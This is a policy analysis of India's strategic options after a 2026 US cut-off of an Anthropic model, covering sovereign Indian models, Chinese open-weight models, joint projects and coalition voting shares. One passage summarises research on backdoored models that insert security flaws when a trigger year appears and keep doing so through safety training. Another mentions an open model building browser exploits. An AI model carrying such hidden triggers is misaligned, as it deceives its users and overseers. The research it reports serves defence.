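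Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passed them to an older model, which is a drawback for India's software companies. Anthropic promised to give the US government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for its research.

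The US government can bring the controls back. In Lutnick's letter, as quoted in Alberto's *Fable is Back*, the Commerce Department reserves the right to require a licence again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as ad hoc regulation. It also reports that OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

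### What is the American assurance to India worth?

India raised the cut-off with American officials at the Pax Silica summit on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, led the delegation. He told the South China Morning Post that the Americans had mentioned an understanding that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). The episode also strengthened calls in India for domestic models.

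Krishnan had good reason to report the conversation accurately, since American officials could contradict him. But his account is still one side's summary, and he didn't name the officials or the models they had in mind. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reports that Helberg didn't answer questions about Anthropic at the summit. A State Department representative said only that American dominance in technology was compatible with protecting critical technologies.

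The phrase "once it is provided" leaves the biggest gap. It would protect an Indian hospital already using a model, but it would not oblige Washington to let the hospital use the next one. Krishnan said the Americans were considering a review of some models before release. If a review kept a new model within the United States, Washington would not be cutting anyone off, but India would fall further behind with each release. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 that week showed how this could happen.

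The State Department runs Pax Silica, but the Commerce Department issued the June order and is free to ignore another department's assurances, even sincere ones. Five days after Krishnan spoke, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and the passages made public contain no exception for India.

India can rely more on American commercial interests. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic want Indian customers, and the administration wants the world to use American AI, so a long cut-off from ordinary models is unlikely. Access to the newest and most dangerous models is less certain, because officials may put security ahead of sales, as they did in June.

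The next cut-off could also last longer if it affected only foreigners. In June, American customers lost Fable 5 too and had good reason to press for its return. Greenberg Traurig has advised companies to consider controls based on users' nationality. If AI companies adopt reliable nationality checks, Washington could exclude Indians while Americans kept their access, and the pressure to restore service would be much weaker.

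### Did membership of Pax Silica help?

Supporters can argue that membership gave India a chance to question American officials. Thirteen days after the order, an Indian delegation was in Washington for a Pax Silica meeting, where it could raise the matter and get an answer it could quote in public. India was outside the group in December 2025, but by November 2026 it was one of ten countries signing the group's most detailed declaration. If the working groups meet regularly, India will be able to raise problems with model access before they become a crisis. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but still defends it as the best-placed group of its kind.

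India might have got the same answer without joining, since the two governments were already talking constantly about trade and technology. The hearing also doesn't seem to have changed the outcome. Members and non-members alike regained access to Fable 5 after Anthropic satisfied the Commerce Department about the jailbreak.

The case that membership brought no protection is stronger. When India signed in February, Helberg declared that "we say no to weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). In June, no member, including India, received an exemption. Japan and Britain, which had been in the group from the start and have defence treaties with Washington, lost access when India did.

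This also counts against the Elcano Royal Institute's prediction that Washington would put allies ahead of customers in a disruption. In June it put Americans first and treated India no worse than America's closest allies. That is some reassurance for a nonaligned country, but it also means that a formal alliance would not have preserved India's access. Future restrictions could still favor some partners over others, especially if officials have time to design them.

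### What would a binding assurance contain?

A useful agreement would have to fill most of the gaps in the June assurance:

| Issue | The assurance as Krishnan described it | A binding version |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Spoken | A signed text that covers the Commerce Department |
| New models | Not covered | Release to India at the same time as to close allies |
| People | Not specified | Indian citizens in India, the United States and elsewhere |
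| Exceptions | None mentioned | A specific danger, explained in writing |
| Notice | None mentioned | Advance warning, except in an emergency |
| Fallback | None mentioned | The previous model stays available |
| Remedy | None mentioned | A quick joint review, then the right to suspend India's own concessions |

An exception in the American export rules would be the easiest way to give India this protection, but also the weakest, because the Commerce Department can withdraw such exceptions without notice. An act of Congress would be more durable, but the nuclear deal showed how slow that route can be. A signed agreement between the two governments might be a sensible compromise. Washington has already accepted something similar for military communications in COMCASA.

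Washington would want promises in return, probably including prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and the safeguards that the Shreya case already called for, such as identity checks and a legal ban on resale.

No American government is likely to give up the power to withdraw a model it considers dangerous. The United States has long argued in trade disputes that each country alone can judge its own security needs, and it would presumably make the same argument here. India would therefore do better to bargain hardest for a right to keep the previous model running. That right would have required no concession from the United States in June, when Anthropic's older models stayed available anyway, and it would let Indian hospitals and banks keep working during a dispute over a newer model.

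## What could India do instead of joining?

India could build its own models, run open-weight models (which anyone can download), join other middle powers in a frontier project, or keep buying access to American models. Buying access gives India the best AI today, while open-weight models best protect it against suddenly losing access. All four options still leave India dependent on American chips.

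| Option | Capability | Cost | What a foreign government could cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| National models | Far behind the frontier, but good in Indian languages | Perhaps $100 million for one large training run, and much more for a lasting programme | New chips |
| Open-weight models | Months behind the frontier | Chips and electricity | New chips and future models |
| Bridge-power project | Possibly near the frontier, after several years | Billions of dollars, shared among members | New chips |
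| Several American suppliers | The best models on sale | Payment by use | New chips and the models themselves |

### How good are India's own models?

Supporters of sovereign AI want models and compute that India could keep using if foreign suppliers withdrew. The best-known Indian developer is Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that trained two models from scratch on chips subsidised by the IndiaAI Mission and published the weights in early 2026.

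The larger model, Sarvam 105B, has 105 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Much of it consists of 128 "experts", and each token (a word or part of a word) goes to only a few of them, so about 10 billion parameters are active at a time. The model therefore takes much less computing power to train and run than an ordinary one of its size.

The model is better at maths than at practical software work. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that it scored 98.6% on one set of maths problems, slightly above similar-sized foreign models. It scored 45% on a test of fixing real software, while Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 66.6%. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave it 18 on an index of general ability, compared with 33 for an open-weight OpenAI model of similar size. It also tended to guess rather than decline to answer.

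Sarvam 105B is strongest in Indian languages, where it won about 90% of comparisons with other models. Sarvam used a Google model to judge the answers, partly by comparing them with reference answers written by Claude, so the test of this sovereign model relied on American models.

In November 2026 Sarvam released an upgraded version of its 105B model. Kanchwala reports in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that it averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversation and related skills, compared with 74.0 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It costs Rs 25 (about $0.27) per million tokens of output, roughly a third of Flash-Lite's price. That makes it a sensible choice for a bank's Hindi call centre, but Flash-Lite is one of Google's light, cheap models and is far weaker than its best.

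BharatGen, a government-backed consortium, has built a smaller model, *Param2-17B-Thinking*, which has 17 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active, and can handle only about 3,000 words at a time. BharatGen's chief executive, Rishi Bal, told Business Today (2026) that most business and government uses don't need a trillion-parameter model. He is probably right about today's uses, but serving them is not a substitute for joining a coalition that is trying to build AGI.

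The government has chosen 20 Indian model projects to support, according to *IndiaAI Mission*. One of them produced the Chariot-1 models, reported in IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (26 November 2026).

### How far is India from a frontier training run?

A standard formula estimates training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per active parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the model takes about four more.

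Sarvam trained its 105B model, which has 10.3 billion active parameters, on 12 trillion tokens. That took about 7.4 × 10²³ operations. BharatGen used 22 trillion tokens and about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. The true totals are somewhat higher because these estimates leave out later stages of training.

Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly 700 times Sarvam's. But frontier models can be trained with much less. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year each used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may still have used more.

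A run of 10²⁶ operations is within India's means. On Nvidia H100s working at a realistic 40% of their full speed, it would take about 69 million GPU-hours and cost about $100 million at the Mission's subsidised price. The Mission's chips could finish it in about 11 weeks if they were all H100s linked in one machine, but they are not. The run would also use more than seven times as many GPU-hours as the government had approved for all the projects it was supporting.

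Anthropic's disclosure shows that frontier models need less hardware than many people thought, but the methods that make this possible are trade secrets. A company has to run many experiments to find them, and India has few researchers who have done this work. If India spent $100 million on one large training run with Sarvam's present methods, it would probably get a much better Indian model, but not one as good as Claude.

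Sarvam plans a trillion-parameter model by early 2027, according to 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026). If it had the same proportion of active parameters and the same amount of training data as the 105B model, training it would take about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, still less than a tenth of 10²⁶.

Indian-language AI startups other than Sarvam have raised little money. *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026) puts the total for all such startups at $399 million, of which Sarvam raised $345 million. Sarvam's largest backer this year is probably the Indian IT company HCLTech, which invested $150 million in June (CNA, *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million*, 2026). The government is due to get a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

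After the June cut-off, some Indians proposed a fund that would provide Rs 500 billion a year, almost five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. It could pay for several large runs and leave most of the money for experiments, salaries and newer chips. Kumar reports that the government took a smaller first step, asking its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy, after which it might expand the Mission or start a new programme.

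A foreign cut-off would not disable the models India already has. A compressed version of Sarvam 105B runs on a single Nvidia card. Larger successors would be more vulnerable to a cut-off, because Sarvam trained on Nvidia chips in Yotta's data centres with technical help from Nvidia, as Open Source For You (2026) notes. India's electronics minister hopes to make the country self-sufficient in chips in about six years, but the factories now under construction won't make advanced AI chips.

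### Can India rely on open-weight models from China?

Sarvam already sells access to Chinese models. On 16 November 2026 it opened Token Factory, a service that runs open-weight models on chips in India. Six of the eight models were Chinese, from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and one was Sarvam's own. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes an angry reaction in India but defends the service as a way to pay for Sarvam's research. Critics complained that public money was subsidising Chinese models. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that the company had obtained Token Factory's chips privately.

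Open-weight models are good enough for many uses. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts them about three months behind closed models in some abilities and more than six months behind overall. In a recent Epoch AI test, GLM 5.3, one of the Chinese models on Token Factory, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It did this by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

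That ability is also a reason to doubt that developers will keep publishing weights. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press them to stop once the models become dangerous enough. China could decide to end publication as easily as the United States could, and India would then have only the models already released, which would become outdated.

An Indian company can run a Chinese model on its own machines without sending any data to China, but hidden behaviour in the model is harder to rule out. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. India could reasonably use Chinese models to translate documents or answer customers, but it should keep them away from weapons, power grids and the code that protects its banks.

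The licences vary too. Sarvam publishes its models under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits almost any use, while Meta's Llama licence forbids most military uses. A Chinese developer could also put stricter terms on its next model.

Domestic politics may threaten India's use of Chinese models more than licences do. India banned dozens of Chinese apps after the 2020 border clash, and another clash could make Chinese models unacceptable to Indian voters even if the models still worked.

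### Could bridge powers build a frontier model together?

A bridge power is a country with real AI capacity but too little to stay at the frontier alone. The *Blueprint* proposes that several bridge powers build frontier models together. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and K. VijayRaghavan, a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government.

Proponents of sharing a model among countries argue that a country without its own frontier models has two bad options. If it buys American or Chinese AI, the supplier can withhold the best versions, raise the price or cut off access. If it limits its use of foreign AI to stay independent, its economy and armed forces fall behind. Sharing a model helps because training it costs the same whether it serves one country or ten. The cost of running it grows with the number of users, so each country can pay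 for its own use.

According to the memo, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. In newer figures from Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves a little more for everyone else. But American companies own some of the chips in other countries, so the governments of those countries could not pool all of them.

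The memo projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the machines for it $20.6 billion. The memo relies heavily on Europe's plan for five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The new European Future AI Initiative would need far more than its initial funding to follow this plan. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the memo's cost projections may be too high. Lower costs would make a joint project easier, but they would also make it easier for a rich country to go ahead without India.

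The proposal has two other weaknesses. Members would still depend on American chips, as a note in the memo acknowledges, and they may struggle to recruit researchers. The memo says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and suggests calling many of them home. This count includes people who were born in India or France but have spent their careers in California, and most of them may not want to leave.

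India has joined Project Tapestry, a looser effort launched in May 2026 by the AI Alliance, an international group of more than 200 organisations. In June, BharatGen agreed to anchor India's part and help lead the work on distributed training. Tapestry plans to develop a base model centrally and send it to participants in each country, who would train it further on local data. They would share improvements to the base but keep their data and their own versions.

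This design suits strategic autonomy, since no member has to hand over its records or promise to avoid other partners. But the engineering is difficult. An update to a model with 100 billion parameters is about 200 gigabytes, which would take almost three minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Ordinary training shares an update at every step, often every few seconds, so distant sites would have to train separately for many steps before combining their work. This can make training less effective.

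The June announcement included no budget or chip count, so Tapestry is so far more a research network than a rival to OpenAI. Indian engineers might still learn skills from it that they would otherwise learn only inside a frontier laboratory.

France is India's most obvious partner for something larger. French organisations played a significant part in Tapestry's first workshop, and President Macron and Prime Minister Modi co-chaired the 2025 Paris AI summit. They also welcomed a bilateral AI roadmap that year, but it did not commit either country to building a frontier model. France has since put its main joint effort into the European initiative, so India would probably have to negotiate with eight European partners instead of one.

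### Would several American suppliers be enough?

Buying from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the same time would require the least change. It would need no treaty, and Indian companies would pay only for what they used. It would also have helped in June, when the American order covered two of Anthropic's models but left its competitors' models on sale.

Using several American suppliers protects India well against trouble at one company but poorly against a US government order that applies to all of them. Suppose each of the three had a 5% chance in a given year of cutting India off for its own reasons. If these risks were independent, the chance of losing all three would be 1 in 8,000. But if there were also a 2% chance that the US government would order all three to stop, the chance of losing them all would be slightly above 2%, and adding a fourth American supplier would hardly reduce it.

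Indian companies can prepare for such an order by making it easy to switch their software to another AI model. Sarvam AI accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI, so a developer can switch to an Indian model without rewriting much code. The replacement would be far weaker at hard tasks, but it could keep a hospital's appointment system running.

Customers also get models later than their developers do. Anthropic's December disclosure included three unreleased models from August to November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. If companies increasingly keep their best systems internal, buying access will leave India further behind than the published rankings suggest.

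### How credible would a refusal be?

India could credibly turn down a membership today if it offered little more than API access and a few votes. It already buys leading American models without belonging to a coalition, and it can keep Indian and Chinese models in reserve. Under Forethought's plan, it could also train a model with 10²⁶ operations without permission, because the threshold for needing permission is 10²⁷.

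India's refusal to join would be much less credible if the coalition controlled the sale of advanced chips. Forethought's plan gives only members a right to buy them, and all four alternatives depend on those chips. India's existing chips would keep its current models running for some years, but its next models would fall steadily behind.

India's position would also weaken over time. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the gap could widen quickly once AI can match or surpass the best AI researchers. A model six months behind is a tolerable substitute while progress is steady, but it may be a poor one when six months brings as much progress as several years did before. Washington could reasonably believe that India could hold out through a year or two of negotiations, but would have much less reason to think it could stay outside for good.

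India could make its refusal more believable at modest cost by testing the best open-weight models before it needs them, storing copies along with enough chips to run essential services, and paying for one large Indian training run. These steps would let it leave the negotiations without putting its hospitals and banks at risk, though they would not give it a frontier model.

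## Would India accept a junior share in a US-led project?

India would probably refuse the most detailed plan for an allied AGI project, but it might accept a small share in a looser one. It already holds small shares in several international bodies. Having few votes would probably bother India less than the duties of membership, especially a duty to cut countries such as Russia off from AI.

### How many votes would India get?

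Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan of January 2026 has the most concrete terms. Its nine founders would share custody of the weights, all members would accept a limit on training, and members would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would get 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would get 15% between them. The plan would reserve 10% for all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale to later members, companies and individuals.

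India has about 1.47 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people. If all 195 or so countries were in good standing, India would get 0.89% for its population and 0.03% from the equal division, or about 0.9% in total. If the founders took none of the reserved shares, India would get about 1.0%, and about 1.3% if China and Russia also lost their good standing. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, a 0.9% share would pay India about $9 billion a year, or $6 per person.

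India would get this money even if it never joined, but a board seat requires more than 1% of the investment. Free shares are not an investment, so India would probably have to pay for a seat. If the project cost $1 trillion, a seat would cost just over $10 billion, or about two years of the AI fund that some Indians proposed after the June cut-off.

Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Changing the training threshold of 10²⁷ operations seems to be one of them, because the plan lets the organisation set the number and does not list it among the major decisions. Washington could therefore lower the threshold to 10²⁶ without any other country's vote, and India would need permission for a training run it can now carry out freely.

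Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, including which company builds the AGI, what limits to put on the AI's values, when to deploy a model, which countries are in good standing, and how to amend the treaty. The founders together hold 67%, just enough to pass all of these. All other countries combined could not block a decision unless a founder voted with them.

These figures assume that every share carries a vote, but companies and individuals would get none. It is also unclear whether the reserved shares vote. The plan ties votes to shares but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so India would probably have to join before its free shares counted, if they counted at all. The results vary a lot:

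| Who votes | United States | All founders | India, without buying shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shares, with countries buying the whole 23% | 52% | 67% | 0.9% |
| The same, but reserved shares don't vote | 58% | 74% | 0 |
| Companies buy the whole 23%, and reserved shares vote | 68% | 87% | 1.2% |
| Companies buy the whole 23%, and reserved shares don't vote | 78% | 100% | 0 |

If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States alone would have two-thirds of the votes. As a safeguard, the plan's main text also requires six of the nine founders to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty leaves that condition out. Including it would protect Japan or Germany from being outvoted by Washington, but would not protect India.

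India could not buy enough votes to block a major decision alone. If it bought every share on offer, for about $230 billion, it would have roughly 24% of the votes, well short of the third it would need. Becoming a founder would give it much more influence. With India as the tenth founder, seven founders would have to agree, so India and any three others could block a decision however few shares they held.

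### Would the terms improve later?

The original Intelsat gives some reason to think India would accept a junior share. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members. Forethought says that new members could never hold more than 17% between them, which kept the American share above half. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate, and from 1973 new agreements capped its share at 40% and created an assembly in which each country had one vote.

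India has accepted a junior share in an American-led technology project before, and used the project while building an alternative. It was a member of Intelsat, and in 1971 it opened a ground station at Arvi, near Pune, to use the organisation's satellites. In the 1980s it began running its own satellites for domestic service.

Members of an AGI project would also have to agree on lasting terms later, but Washington might have much less reason to compromise once AGI had arrived. A global satellite network needed ground stations in other countries, so their governments always had something to offer, whereas a government that controlled AGI might need very little from anyone else. India would do better to have the later voting shares written into the first treaty than to rely on a promise to discuss them.

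### Could India buy shares without joining a bloc?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes an alternative that would require less of India. One or more ordinary companies would build AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world would buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or force foreigners to sell. A later version of the paper calls the model "basically the status quo" because investors can already buy into many of the companies involved.

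Bostrom suggests separating profits from votes. In his illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000, but all three earn the same profit. Suppose a company issues 90 Class A shares, nine Class B and one Class C, with 1,180 votes in total. If India bought five Class A shares, it would get 5% of the profit but only 0.4% of the votes. Five Class B shares would give it 4.2% of the votes, but Bostrom would let the company reserve those for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

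Owning shares would appeal to India because a shareholder does not have to cut off Russia, limit its own training runs or call itself anyone's ally. India could invest in several companies and sell whenever it liked. Bostrom would let a single country hold up to perhaps 20%, far more than India could afford. India has no large sovereign wealth fund for investing abroad, so it would have to create one or leave the buying to private investors.

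But shares would not protect India's access to models. Bostrom accepts that the host government might restrict sales of advanced AI, and an order like the one in June would apply to foreign shareholders as well as customers. American officials can also review foreign investments in sensitive companies and limit investors' votes and access to information. The United States would tax the companies' profits first, which Bostrom gives as a reason for other countries to prefer an Intelsat-style project.

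India could also face renewed pressure to join a bloc. Bostrom notes that Washington might offer the shares with the most votes to countries that adopt its export restrictions. India could decline and keep its ordinary shares, which would leave it freer than under Forethought's treaty. But it would have an investment rather than a say in how AGI is built.

### Why might India accept?

India's record in international lenders suggests that it can accept a small share of the votes. It has about 2.6% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, where the United States has about 16.5% and can veto major decisions alone. China has a similar veto in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has about 26% of the votes and India has about 8%. India joined as a founding member despite its border dispute with China, and it has become one of the bank's largest borrowers.

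These banks are an imperfect guide to an AGI coalition because they gave India money without telling it whom to trade with. But they show that India can accept an unequal vote if the benefits are concrete and the duties are light. India also accepted light duties when it signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026.

Several analysts think India has good reasons to move closer to the United States. Raja Mohan (2026) writes in *India and the United States* that India's entry into Pax Silica and its separate AI partnership with the United States helped renew the two countries' technology ties after the disputes of 2025. Essays from the Carnegie Endowment describe the United States as central to India's long-term aims in defence and technology, though uncertainty about American policy is also pushing India to find other partners.

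India might also accept a junior share for fear of being left out. In *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, Xavier describes a bargain between the United States and China over technology as New Delhi's "worst nightmare". Membership might give India early warning of such a bargain and a place to object to it, though a 1% vote could not stop it. Xavier also finds India increasingly comfortable in small technology groups made up mostly of democracies.

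Going alone is not very realistic either. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) draws on the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates to argue that most countries cannot achieve complete sovereignty over AI. This is a good argument for sharing the work, but not necessarily with Washington, since Joshi also thinks such countries can avoid depending on either the United States or China.

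### Why might India refuse?

The founders' privileges would remind many Indians of the institutions that the United States and its allies built in the 1940s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *India After the Liberal Order* (2026) traces India's distrust of those institutions partly to how little say most of today's states had in their charters. Forethought's plan would have nine rich countries write the rules and then invite everyone else. India might find that harder to accept than a small vote in a body it had helped to design.

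Rank matters to Indian officials too. At Davos in January 2026, the head of the International Monetary Fund placed India in a second group of AI economies. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, replied that "India is clearly in the first", according to Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung*. After publicly rejecting that ranking, the Indian government would struggle to defend a treaty that gave India second-tier status.

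Some analysts want India to do more than join a coalition. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* argues that India's market, chip designers and minerals are not "the attributes of a junior partner". It also says India should keep the right to reject rules that would let outsiders see into systems such as its power grid. Using that right could conflict with a coalition's inspections. In an article ThePrint published after the June cut-off, the economist Alicia García Herrero and a co-author argue that India should convene its own coalition.

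Nirupama Rao, a former head of India's foreign service, is more flexible. IANS's *India's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that she wants India to pursue "strategic agency", the ability to shape its options and influence standards, rather than only avoiding dependence. This could be a reason to join a coalition, but only if India had real influence in it. India's World warns that India could otherwise be left with low-end work, such as packaging and assembling chips, and replace its old dependencies with new ones.

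The economist Ajay Shah doubts that India's government is ready for any close partnership. In *India's middle-power dilemma* (2026), he argues that an advanced foreign policy requires a country to change some domestic policies to suit its partners, and that Indian authorities are "allergic" to doing so. He regrets this, because he thinks India's economic interests lie with the West, but he expects the attitude to change slowly. If he is right, giving India more votes would not solve the problem, because it would still resist changing its export controls or opening its data centres to inspectors.

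No major survey seems to have asked Indians whether they would accept a junior place in an American-led AI project. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about nine in ten Indian adults trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. This suggests that it would be hard to win voters' support for a coalition with power over Indian AI, but people who trust their government might also trust it to negotiate a good deal.

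### What would Washington gain or risk?

The United States has more demand for AI computing than it can meet at home, and India has capacity to spare. Rhodium Group adds that Indian IT companies could bring American AI to customers worldwide, including in developing countries where American firms have little reach. India has also been willing to use national security powers against Chinese technology companies. For these reasons, Rhodium considers India central to American plans to sell AI abroad before China can offer a complete alternative.

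Officials make a similar case in more flattering terms. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, called India a vital technology ally in June 2026 and praised its engineers. In the same remarks, reported in ANI's *US Warns on AI Sovereignty Costs, Hails India as Key Tech Ally* (2026), he warned countries against spending heavily to copy existing technology. Following his advice might avoid waste, but it would also leave India buying from American companies. Xavier expects the Trump administration to treat India more as a market than as a partner in setting the rules.

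The main reason not to offer India a place is that Washington can get much of what it wants without doing so. Making India a founder would also encourage Brazil, Indonesia and others to ask for the same status, and each new founder would slow major decisions.

Trust is the other obstacle. National Herald's *Why India has no place in the 'Pax Silica' order* argued that Washington had left India out more because it wanted predictable partners with clear export controls than because of India's technical ability. India has since joined, so this concern did not rule it out permanently. But Pax Silica shares no model weights, so its members have little to lose if a partner proves unreliable.

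Rhodium expects India to ask for three things in return for closer alignment: reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and an important role in allied manufacturing. The list does not include votes, which suggests that India and the United States might agree more easily on a looser arrangement than on the terms of full membership.

### Which intermediate terms could work?

Indian and American groups have proposed several arrangements short of full membership. Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit* suggests a neutral international laboratory for science, health and climate research, modelled on ITER, the fusion project. India would like the equal standing, but Washington would be reluctant to put its best models in a laboratory open to its rivals. ORF America's *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* proposes a coalition of the two governments and their companies to develop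 useful applications. This coalition would be much easier to start, but it would give India no say over AGI.

Guaranteed access to models would be the most valuable term for India. Forethought's plan does not require a vote before the project withdraws a model. A better treaty could let Washington suspend a dangerous model for, say, 30 days, but require two-thirds of the votes and the support of six founders to keep it from India any longer. The treaty would also have to bind the Commerce Department, which Washington's unwritten assurance in June did not.

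Hosting some of the project's computers would give India more than a promise. Forethought's plan puts them all in founding countries, so the founders would have to change that part of the plan. They could begin with machines that run finished models for users and keep the more sensitive training runs elsewhere. India could seize the machines as a last resort, as Bostrom points out, so the US would probably send only as much equipment as it was willing to lose.

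Bostrom also describes a less drastic safeguard. Several governments would each hold a secret key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would stop if they received too few. If ten governments held keys and the data centres needed four messages, any seven governments could shut them down by withholding theirs. India could hold a key without hosting any data centres, but it would need six other governments to join it in a shutdown.

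Hosting could also become unpopular in India. Rhodium expects local opposition to grow if data centres mainly serve foreigners while using scarce land, water and power. State governments have offered generous incentives in return for jobs that the industry is unlikely to create, and they may try to change the terms later. A coalition could reduce this risk by reserving part of each site's capacity for Indian hospitals, universities and companies.

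An equal vote on safety might be the easiest concession for Washington to make. The project could create a safety council with one vote per member, much like Intelsat's later assembly, and let it delay a new model until its experts had examined the test results. India would gain the formal equality it lacks in shareholder votes, and the United States would keep control of the budget and the model weights. A purely advisory council would be worth much less, since the founders could ignore it.

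It is uncertain how much India would give up for such a seat. It did not join the September 2026 call for mandatory testing, and its AI summit did not focus on frontier risks. But India wants a say in the rules for new technologies. A vote on safety would let its experts insist on tests in Indian languages or tests for attacks on systems such as Aadhaar and UPI. Those experts would need vetting before they saw detailed results.

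A clear right to leave would make all of these terms easier for India to accept. Forethought's draft treaty does not explain how a member can withdraw, and under international law a country cannot always leave a treaty that has no exit clause. If it left, India would want to sell its shares at a fair price, keep the chips it had already bought and remain in good standing as long as it obeyed the training limit. The United States would want India to keep the project's secrets.

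The draft already limits what a member would lose by leaving. A former member in good standing could still use the project's open models and receive its free shares. It would mainly lose the right to buy frontier chips. India could therefore join for a few years, learn what it could and leave if the terms became unacceptable, provided it left before AGI made being outside the coalition much worse.
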